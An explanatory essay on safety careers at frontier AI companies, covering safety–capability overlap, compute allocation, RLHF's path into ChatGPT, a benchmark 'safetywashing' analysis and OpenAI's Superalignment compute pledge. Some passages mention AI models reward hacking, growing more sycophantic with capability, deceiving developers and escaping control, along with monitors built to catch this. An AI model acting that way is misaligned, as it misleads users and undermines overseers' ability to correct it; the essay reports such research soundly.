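# Doing safety work inside AI companies: how far a job can be shaped, and how to judge a safety team

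## Safety work and capability work at an AI company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their staff make the models more powerful, and others try to keep the models from causing serious harm. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI apply for both kinds of job, and they disagree about how much safety work each allows.

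An engineer who cares about safety might have two offers from the same company. One is on its safety team, and the other is on a team that trains the next model, where the manager says there is room for safety projects. The safety team may well be the better choice, but job titles are a less reliable guide than they seem, because someone on a safety team can spend a year making a product easier to sell, and someone on a training team can build the monitor that catches a model misbehaving.

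### Where the line runs

The main aim of safety work is to prevent serious harm from AI models. It includes alignment (making a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, safeguards against misuse, and security. The main effect of capability work is to let models do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Because one definition is based on aim and the other on effect, a single project can meet both. Much then depends on what people do with the result, as three examples show.

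Suppose a team writes questions that only someone with working knowledge of dangerous pathogens could answer, and tests each new model on them. If a high score obliges the company to add safeguards before release, the test reduces a risk. If nobody acts on the score, the team has measured the danger without reducing it. A training team could also use the same questions to improve a model it hopes to sell to drug developers, and then the test helps to build the ability that its authors were worried about. Google DeepMind's testing for hacking ability is a real example of the first outcome. Neel Nanda, who runs a research team there, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for offensive cyber capabilities. The company had already said that it would have protections in place by a later threshold, so the warning created a lot of interest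 in building them early.

The second example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that makes a model follow instructions. People compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. A model that ignores its instructions is both a hazard and a bad product. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counted RLHF as safety research, partly because later safety techniques built on it, but acknowledged that it generates economic value. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) noted that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field. That would be capability spillover, in which safety work also makes models more capable or more marketable.

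Nanda doesn't think overlap with capability work is a mark against a safety project. He is even suspicious of safety work that has no path to making models more useful, with exceptions such as evaluations, since the goal is a model that does what people want. He proposes asking whether the work advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. That seems a better question than whether the work advances capabilities at all, but it is hard to answer in advance, and the person answering usually has a job that depends on the answer.

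The third example is preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model. An engineer who secures the servers may only want to stop rivals from copying an expensive product, but the same protections keep out criminal groups and hostile states. Read literally, the definition above excludes this engineer's work from safety work, which suggests that intent alone can't separate safety work from capability work. 80,000 Hours guessed that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, but said that the benefit of a job in the same company's communications department does depend on how responsible the company is.

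### The main kinds of safety work

Companies divide the field in different ways. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic names four areas:

- security, which guards the models against theft, sabotage and manipulation;
- safeguards, which prevent dangerous use of the models by customers or inside the company;
- alignment, which aims to ensure that the models don't cause harm on their own account;
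- policy, which works out and argues for ways that governments could manage the risks.

AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025) is an interview with a Google DeepMind research scientist about the company's technical plan, which separates misuse from misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses the model to cause harm, and misalignment is when the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The two require rather different staff. Someone who blocks requests for weapons advice needs to know about weapons and users, while someone who studies whether a model deceives its developers needs to know about training.

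Alignment work is further divided into building and checking. Anthropic's 2023 document called the building side "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. It called the checking side "alignment science", meaning research into whether those methods work and will keep working in stronger models. The company's more recent work includes both. Its *Alignment Science Blog* describes an automated agent for safety fine-tuning (further training meant to correct unsafe behaviour) and a way to search, before release, for the kinds of question that reliably make a model break character. Other groups on Anthropic's research page work on interpretability, stress-test models to find the full extent of their abilities, or study how AI affects people and society.

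Many safety jobs involve no research. 80,000 Hours lists jobs in governance, information security, and designing and applying the rules for releasing a model. It guesses that operations jobs that help a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company are often useful too.

An applicant with a particular line of research in mind shouldn't assume that a company will want it. IAPS's *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a study by a policy think tank, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It found few or no papers on three topics, and expected little growth in the companies' incentives to study them: models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. The incentives it considered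 were reputation, regulation and whether the research makes products more useful. The count is old and leaves out unpublished work, so it's a poor guide to what any team does today, though the list of incentives is probably less out of date.

### Four ways to hold the job

The engineer's first offer is the simplest arrangement, a job on a dedicated safety team, meaning a group assigned to safety work. Such a team can have real freedom. Nanda said that his has "quite a lot of autonomy" to pick problems, including ones that nobody else will find urgent for another six or twelve months. A new hire doesn't have the same freedom as the team, though. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join such a team, warns that all but quite senior people should expect to spend most of their effort speeding up an existing agenda.

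A second arrangement puts the safety post inside a training or product team. The employee works beside the people who build the product, so a finding can lead to a fix sooner, and reports to a manager whose main duty is the product. The work may involve subjects like how ChatGPT responds to users in mental-health distress, on which Andrea Vallone formerly led safety research at OpenAI, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). Employees can also be moved to another team without choosing it. When OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in 2024, it spread the staff among other teams, Fortune (2024) reported.

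The engineer's second offer is a capability post with some safety projects. Accepting it means a bet on tilting a role, that is, on shifting the content of a job toward safety work without necessarily changing employer or title. The starting point matters here, because 80,000 Hours judges that the main effect of the vast majority of jobs at these companies is to help the company succeed and to speed up progress toward transformative AI. Still, some projects suit both halves of such a job. Nanda's example is software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch reward hacking, where a model finds a trick that earns a high score without doing the task. Customers dislike reward hacking, and the same software could later watch for something worse. (Whether the company would have built it without this particular engineer, the hire's counterfactual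 effect, is a separate matter.)

Or the engineer could take the training job and plan to transfer to the safety team later. Safety teams sometimes invite such transfers. In his interview, Nanda asked good engineers, especially those already at Google, to get in touch about a small group that builds tools for safety researchers, and said they didn't need to know anything about research or machine learning. But the contract usually doesn't guarantee a planned transfer, and until it happens the person does capability work full time. 80,000 Hours had also heard of companies steering people in the other direction, by nudging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for different ones during the hiring process.

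### Who decides what an employee works on

Day to day, the manager decides what someone works on. The manager works from priorities set by a research lead, who can change a whole team's direction, as Nanda describes doing with his own team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Leads also change. Nanda joined Google DeepMind to do individual research, but the lead stepped down within months and he took over. A manager's verbal promise of "room for safety projects" will probably hold only while that manager stays in the job.

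Above the lead, no single person in a large company weighs every project. According to Nanda, senior people delegate decisions to many others, each of whom protects some interest of the company, and disagreements go up to someone with the authority to settle them. He found a lot of safety work that nobody objected to and nobody was doing, though he had expected any useful idea to have an owner already. An employee therefore has a fair amount of freedom to do work that doesn't burden other teams, and less when it does.

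A monitor that flags users who attempt cybercrime shows where the costs begin. To study the idea, the engineer needs a lead's agreement. To get it into a product, the engineer needs the people who run the product, and by Nanda's account they'll want to know:

- whether it works, and on a problem they care about;
- how much it harms performance, for instance by going off during ordinary, harmless use;
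- how much it adds to the cost of running the model;
- how much it disturbs code that other teams share.

A separate program that only reads the model's text output meets less resistance than a change to the model's inner workings, because such a change could break something for everyone who uses the same code. It also helps a good deal to have the code written before proposing it.

Companies use compute, or computing power, to train, run and study models. Experiments on large models require it, so whoever allocates compute decides much of the research. At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen helps decide which ideas get compute. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with him, describes a ranking of 300 internal projects. Fortune (2024) reported that the company set compute budgets at quarterly meetings, and that researchers could request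 "flex" compute between meetings but executives could refuse these requests.

Even senior researchers can be refused resources. The American Bazaar, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after the company had repeatedly turned down his requests for more resources. He was studying how models could keep learning over time, so the company wasn't singling out safety work. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) attributed such departures to a shift of resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. A safety researcher with an experimental project competes for the same resources.

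Once a company has set a launch date, testing has to fit into the time left, and staff below the executives may be unable to move the date. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to Fortune's sources. Fortune also reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Nanda says that a fix rushed out because a problem is blocking a launch tends to be shallower than one prepared beforehand.

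### Where an arrangement can fail

Under any of the four arrangements, a company can leave a good safety technique unused, or a product team can adopt the part that sells and drop the rest. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also describes "safetywashing", in which a company gets good publicity from research that does nothing for safety. The essay adds that this may be hard to notice at the time and impossible to predict, since a company can move people to other projects after they join. Publicity alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because useful research also makes for good publicity.

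Resources are the next weak point, and they include colleagues and working hours as well as compute. For the engineer's second offer, the question is whether the safety projects would keep their hours and their share of compute if the training team fell behind, or get only what is left over after the launch. A dedicated team has its own budget line, which is easier to defend but also easier for an executive to find and cut.

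Decision rights, which people sometimes confuse with influence, are the formal power to delay, change or stop the training, internal use or release of a model. Nanda credits his manager, Rohin Shah, with moving Google DeepMind in safer directions largely by being an adviser whom decision makers trust, and he thinks that exaggerating dangers would damage that trust. Such influence can achieve a lot, but an executive can stop taking advice when following it would require a large sacrifice. A written threshold, like the one for cyber capabilities, makes a warning more awkward to ignore. Someone must still judge whether the model has crossed it, and it matters a great deal whether that person is also responsible for meeting the launch date.

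Freedom to speak affects the other three, because colleagues and outsiders mostly learn about unused research, missing compute or an overruled warning from someone who is able to tell them. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Current employees face milder pressure. The economist Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informal promotion of the company, according to TechBriefly. Rules also differ between teams at the same company. The essay's author reported that Anthropic's interpretability team generally didn't discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders, while its alignment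 science team did so more widely.

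## How reinforcement learning from human feedback went from safety research to product

RLHF is probably the best-documented case of capability spillover at an AI company. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed it as a first step towards harder safety problems, and less than six years later it was part of ChatGPT. People still disagree about whether those researchers did more good than harm. The disagreement matters to anyone considering a safety job today, who has to make the same guesses without hindsight.

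### Teaching a goal by comparison

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward, a number that software calculates. This works well for an Atari game, which keeps score. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that nobody knows how to write the score for scrambling an egg. A designer can write a rough substitute, but the system may then maximise it without doing what the designer wanted. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this difficulty to the concern that AI systems would pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

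Their solution was to let a person judge the behaviour. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or skips the pair.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
3. The system trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

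The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the scores add up to a total, R. The method then assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two totals. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and if A is two points ahead, about 88%. (Chess ratings turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.) Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If the model gave A 73%, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The method also assumes that people answer at random a tenth of the time, since raters make some mistakes even when one clip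 is obviously better.

The experiments took only 30 minutes to five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. The method appealed to safety researchers because a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform one or write a formula for it.

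### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, told the history in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

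Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough. People can't easily judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a model could behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was more interested in methods that might fix these problems, such as having AI systems help people with parts of the judging. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might eventually fail. He hoped a working version would change their minds.

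By Christiano's account, applying RLHF to language models took longer than he had planned. A prototype in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members of this safety team then started applying the method to OpenAI's products themselves, and their effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe.

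*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents the product, InstructGPT, as a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. The researchers started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web pages rather than to do what a user asks. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (some 13,000 prompts). The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings (33,000 prompts). Finally, they trained the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly (31,000 prompts). Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

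The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Safety also improved in some respects. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but showed no significant improvement on bias.

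RLHF mainly changed how much of a model's ability a customer could get just by asking. It didn't make the small model more knowledgeable than one a hundred times its size, and it lowered performance on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company that sells access to models had good reason to adopt the method whatever it thought about safety.

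OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. It had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to a UBS estimate quoted in a comment on Christiano's essay.

### The case that this work does net harm

Some critics conclude that people who care about safety should stay out of these companies altogether. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives several reasons, and the one that concerns spillover is commercial. Spelled out, it has four premises:

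1. Models that ignore instructions or embarrass their owners are hard to sell, and alignment techniques fix this.
2. Better sales attract money and competitors, which bring dangerous models closer.
3. Faster progress leaves less time to make those models safe.
4. The safety benefits of the work are too small to make up for the lost time.

InstructGPT is good evidence that alignment techniques help sales, though it doesn't show how much a cheaper technique would have helped. ChatGPT's success makes it plausible that sales lead to investment. Most of the disagreement is about how large the safety benefits are. Remmelt thinks that safety researchers can't catch up with the engineers who keep scaling the models, and that many of these researchers end up in nearly ceremonial roles.

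Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the fundamental danger is that superintelligent AI would confer immense power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the AI escapes control. If so, even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous when the wrong people use it. Alignment work could then succeed completely and still do harm by making such a model arrive sooner.

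This could also happen outside companies, since a university group could publish the same technique. According to Remmelt, working inside a company adds the risk of being reassigned, and also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

In the comments on Remmelt's post, Derek Shiller replied that safety research at big companies isn't obviously ceremonial. He thought that capability researchers would take the risks more seriously if they had lunch daily with someone who was worried, and that only employees can act as whistleblowers. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux, and said he would have some hope if employees actually did it. Benjamin Hilton, answering for 80,000 Hours, disagreed that safety research at these companies is net harmful, and said that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers. His organisation did take down two of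 the listings Remmelt had complained about, including one for a software engineer on a human data team. Shiller's points are reasonable, but they add benefits to weigh against the argument about sales and don't rebut it.

### How large was the speed-up?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano mostly defends the work by arguing that it sped up AI only slightly. He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other workarounds could fix the obvious problems. In his view, the more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that someone else would build it (replaceability, covered in a later section). Safety researchers were also a small share of the field, and they weren't trying to speed it up.

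He also doubted that holding RLHF back would gain useful time. He thought people would underestimate the models for longer, then notice their mistake and catch up abruptly. And he expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers could study systems much closer to being dangerous, so an early delay would help less than it seems.

Christiano later added a footnote estimating the harm. He "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and on training early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. That would have brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He placed himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, but outside the top 10.

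Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, thought this was far too low. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and he recalled that the research's defenders had denied it. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano credited the chat interface, the easy access, and a public that hadn't noticed how good the models already were. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have done about as well.

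Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they converted the money into time. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and on that broad definition Christiano was happy to accept the $10 billion. Christiano guessed that cancelling the release of ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI and feared a race between Microsoft and Google. Nobody in the exchange derived a figure from data, and these guesses cover ChatGPT as a whole, so they aren't directly comparable to the few days that Christiano estimated for his own work.

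Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, so it briefly looked like a test of whether imitation could replace RLHF. Habryka considered the chatbot unfit to sell, which would mean that imitation was a poor substitute. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. A further suggestion was that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones. If that's right, Christiano's estimate is probably too low, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about bad answers.

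One reader argued in the comments that either others would have developed RLHF anyway, so Christiano's work made no difference, or they wouldn't have, so it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm still has to be compared with the benefits. That seems right, but the comparison has to count the head start as both a harm and a benefit. If RLHF arrived a year early, the companies gained a year of sales and safety researchers gained a year to study its failures, and the net effect depends largely on how they used that time.

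Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work RLHF was supposed to enable didn't work well on GPT-3, which may be the most damaging concession in the exchange. He had expected debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and related methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He said safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suit smaller models. He also thought the stronger argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all.

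### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

Nanda's test, whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general, calls for some way to tell the two apart. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, offer one for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on general capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
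2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most (the first principal component). Each model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation with the capability score. A correlation of 100% means that both put the models in the same order, and −100% means the opposite order.

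The analysis used 12 capability benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, with 27 base models and 26 chat models. Among the chat models, the single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

MT-Bench, which rates conversations by how well people would like the answers, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. The paper treats it as a standard test of alignment with human preferences. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, though this comparison slightly overstates MT-Bench's link to capability, because MT-Bench was compared with a combined score, which is less noisy than a single test. At the other extreme, a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user seems to want, had a correlation of −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

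The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration correlated with the accuracy of chat models at 95.5% when it was measured by the Brier score, and at 20.1% when it was measured by root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a company can improve its score just by training a better model.

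A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability mainly shows that the score will probably rise as models get bigger. A company can therefore present ordinary progress as a safety achievement, and Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers may do more good on problems that scale won't solve. The correlation doesn't show that the property being measured is unimportant, or that a particular technique works only by making the model more capable. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% in its multiple-choice version. Yet InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to its questions about twice as often as GPT-3, even though it had the same underlying design and did slightly worse on some ordinary tests. The correlation comes from comparing 26 models with each other, which is a different experiment from comparing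 one model with and without a technique. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate safety progress, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular.

The InstructGPT comparison also shows a limit of the method, because correlations with capability benchmarks are a poor guide to whether customers will pay for the result. Capability tests before and after RLHF would have shown a small loss, but the technique still went into the most successful AI product of its time.

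A low correlation is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that a benchmark is good, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared how 56 benchmarks rank models, gives some reason for the warning. Benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed, but those labelled as testing refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often didn't, and their correlations were frequently near or below zero. They aren't necessarily bad tests, because a concept such as bias may have several independent parts. But a company that reports progress on one refusal benchmark may have made none on another.

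Separating safety from capability also faces a more basic objection. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats safety as a judgment about potential harm, which depends on users and context as well as on the model. By that standard, GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design weapons. Ren and colleagues partly agree, since their own results for knowledge useful in making weapons got much worse as models became more capable.

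Another weakness is that models from one company share data, staff and training methods, so a correlation across companies may partly reflect who made the models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, checks for this by leaving out one company at a time. It also controls for capability before comparing a model's results on different tests. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory. The 2024 figures come from models such as Llama-3 70B, which are far weaker than today's, and the correlations may have changed since.

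### What to ask about a project

An applicant usually can't run such an analysis, but the team can often supply the evidence. These questions should bring most of it out:

- Would the company's next model fix the problem anyway? Ask how the last few models scored on the project's main test. If each did better without special effort, the work is probably hurrying along something that was already coming.
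- What happened when the team applied the technique to one model and changed nothing else? Ask about general capability and customer preference as well as safety. In InstructGPT's case, customer preference would have been the number to watch.
- Which product team wants the result? If a launch is waiting for it, the company has a strong reason to get the work done with or without this hire.
- What safety work does the project make possible, and does that work succeed on the models available now? Christiano had a good answer to the first half in 2017 and was wrong about the second.
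- Who will see the results? A published method helps product teams at rival companies as well as their safety teams, and Remmelt worries that research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
- How much of the job consists of training the model itself? For the engineer with an offer from a training team, this may matter more than the spillover from any safety project on the side.

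## The computing power OpenAI promised its Superalignment team

Christiano expected RLHF to fail once models did things that people couldn't judge. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work on that problem, and promised the effort 20% of its computing power. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, amid complaints that most of the computing power had never arrived. It's hard to say how far OpenAI fell short, partly because it never told the team how it would calculate the 20%.

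### The plan and the pledge

The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, who had helped develop RLHF in 2017. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade, and that nobody yet knew how to control it. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, which included producing evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problems were solved.

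Their main goal was an automated alignment researcher, a system roughly as good as a human at this kind of research. OpenAI could then run it on vast amounts of compute and have it do much of the remaining work. Before anyone could trust such a system, the team would have to do three things:

- find a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, by having AI systems help with the judging and by studying how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones;
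- check the result, with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model;
- test the checks themselves, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them.

The team's plan needed a lot of compute for experiments, and far more at the end, when the automated researcher would do the work.

Leike and Sutskever worded the pledge in two ways. At the top of the announcement, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they wrote that OpenAI would devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and would do so "over the next four years". They called the Superalignment team the company's chief bet in basic research, but expected many teams to contribute. The first wording sounds as if the new team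 would get all of the promised compute, while the second sounds as if several teams working on the problem would share it.

The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". It left out the words "to date", so readers could easily overestimate the pledge as a fifth of everything the company would own or rent until 2027. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one.

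In December 2023 the team published an experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation. People supervising a superintelligence would be weaker than it is, so the researchers imitated this by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly at GPT-2's level. On language tasks, GPT-4 did clearly better than its supervisor, but worse than when it trained on correct answers.

### What the team received

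For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One source said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The quarterly budget gave the team far less compute than OpenAI had promised, and executives routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team of these decisions, and the sources said that Mira Murati and others helped make them. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

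His sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. That makes their motives and access to budget figures hard to assess. But there were several, they agreed on the main point, and Leike said some of it publicly.

The sources agreed less about when the shortages started. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the firing, but after the staff rebelled he said he regretted it. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. That left the team without the only member who had enough influence to win arguments about its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

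Both accounts could be true, since the shortage could have started early and then got worse. But if the team was already short of computing power in the autumn of 2023, even a co-founder who was chief scientist and a board member couldn't get OpenAI to honour a pledge he had co-written. That is discouraging for an applicant who hears that a safety team has a powerful sponsor.

### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

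Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, within days of each other. Leike explained in a series of posts that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research harder and harder to do. He also thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on subjects including security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He feared that the company wasn't on course to get these right, and wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

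Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the next day. They thanked Leike, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and said they would accept release delays if a model took longer to meet the company's safety bar. According to Kahn, they also described an approach that put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work for future ones. In the passages that Kahn and Axios quote, they didn't mention the 20%.

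Their reply contains a reasonable case for spending less on Superalignment. If researchers learn most from current models, a large budget set aside for superintelligence may be premature. OpenAI had made the opposite case ten months earlier, arguing that methods that work on current models would not be enough. A company can change its mind about that, but it would have been better to announce the change and withdraw the pledge than to leave the team asking for compute each quarter.

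OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. It said this would bring them into its wider research organisation, where they would be less isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that possibility seriously, though he also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Taken literally, OpenAI's pledge promised the compute to a problem and ran until 2027, but after the reorganisation there was no longer a team whose job was to claim it.

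Many of the people left too. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI, and that about 16 remained by August. He thought people were "individually giving up", and described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Kokotajlo's count covers more than the Superalignment team, and he made it after leaving. He also said that some who stayed had found similar work on other teams, so the research doesn't necessarily stop when a team is shut down.

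### How much 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which schedule the pledge implied. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for a total of 20%, or 1% or 2% in the early years and most of the rest in the fourth.

As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total tripled every year. The table compares two of the schedules with a fifth of the company's total compute at each date.

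| | Total compute | 20 units held throughout | 5 units a year | Units needed for a true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 20 |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 60 |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 180 |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 540 |

Even the generous schedule, in which the team keeps 20 units throughout, leaves it with less than 1% of the company's compute after three years. With those 20 units, the team may no longer be able to run experiments on the newest models, which have grown along with the total. Its share depends heavily on how fast the total grows. If the total only doubled each year, 20 units would still be 2.5% of it in July 2026.

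If the company's total compute is fixed within each year, it would have 4,000 unit-years over the four years, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year. A fifth of that is 800 unit-years. Holding 20 units throughout would give the team 80, and 5 units a year would give it 20. The most ambitious reading would therefore give the team 40 times as much compute as the least ambitious, and a journalist could fairly have summarised any of these readings as "20% of compute".

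The late schedule is the most awkward for the team, because OpenAI could provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last and still reach the same 20 unit-years. Under that schedule, a team with 1% of the company's compute in May 2024 would have had no formal grounds for complaint.

The word "secured" is also unclear, because a company can sign a contract for chips that arrive years later. "Compute" is unclear too, since it could mean all of OpenAI's computing power or only the part used for research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used press reports to divide OpenAI's 2024 compute spending into $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, mostly for customers) and $1 billion for research. A fifth of the total would be about $1.2 billion, and a fifth of the research part would be $200 million. These figures are only a rough guide, since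 the reports spread the research cost over several years and the pledge concerned compute secured by mid-2023.

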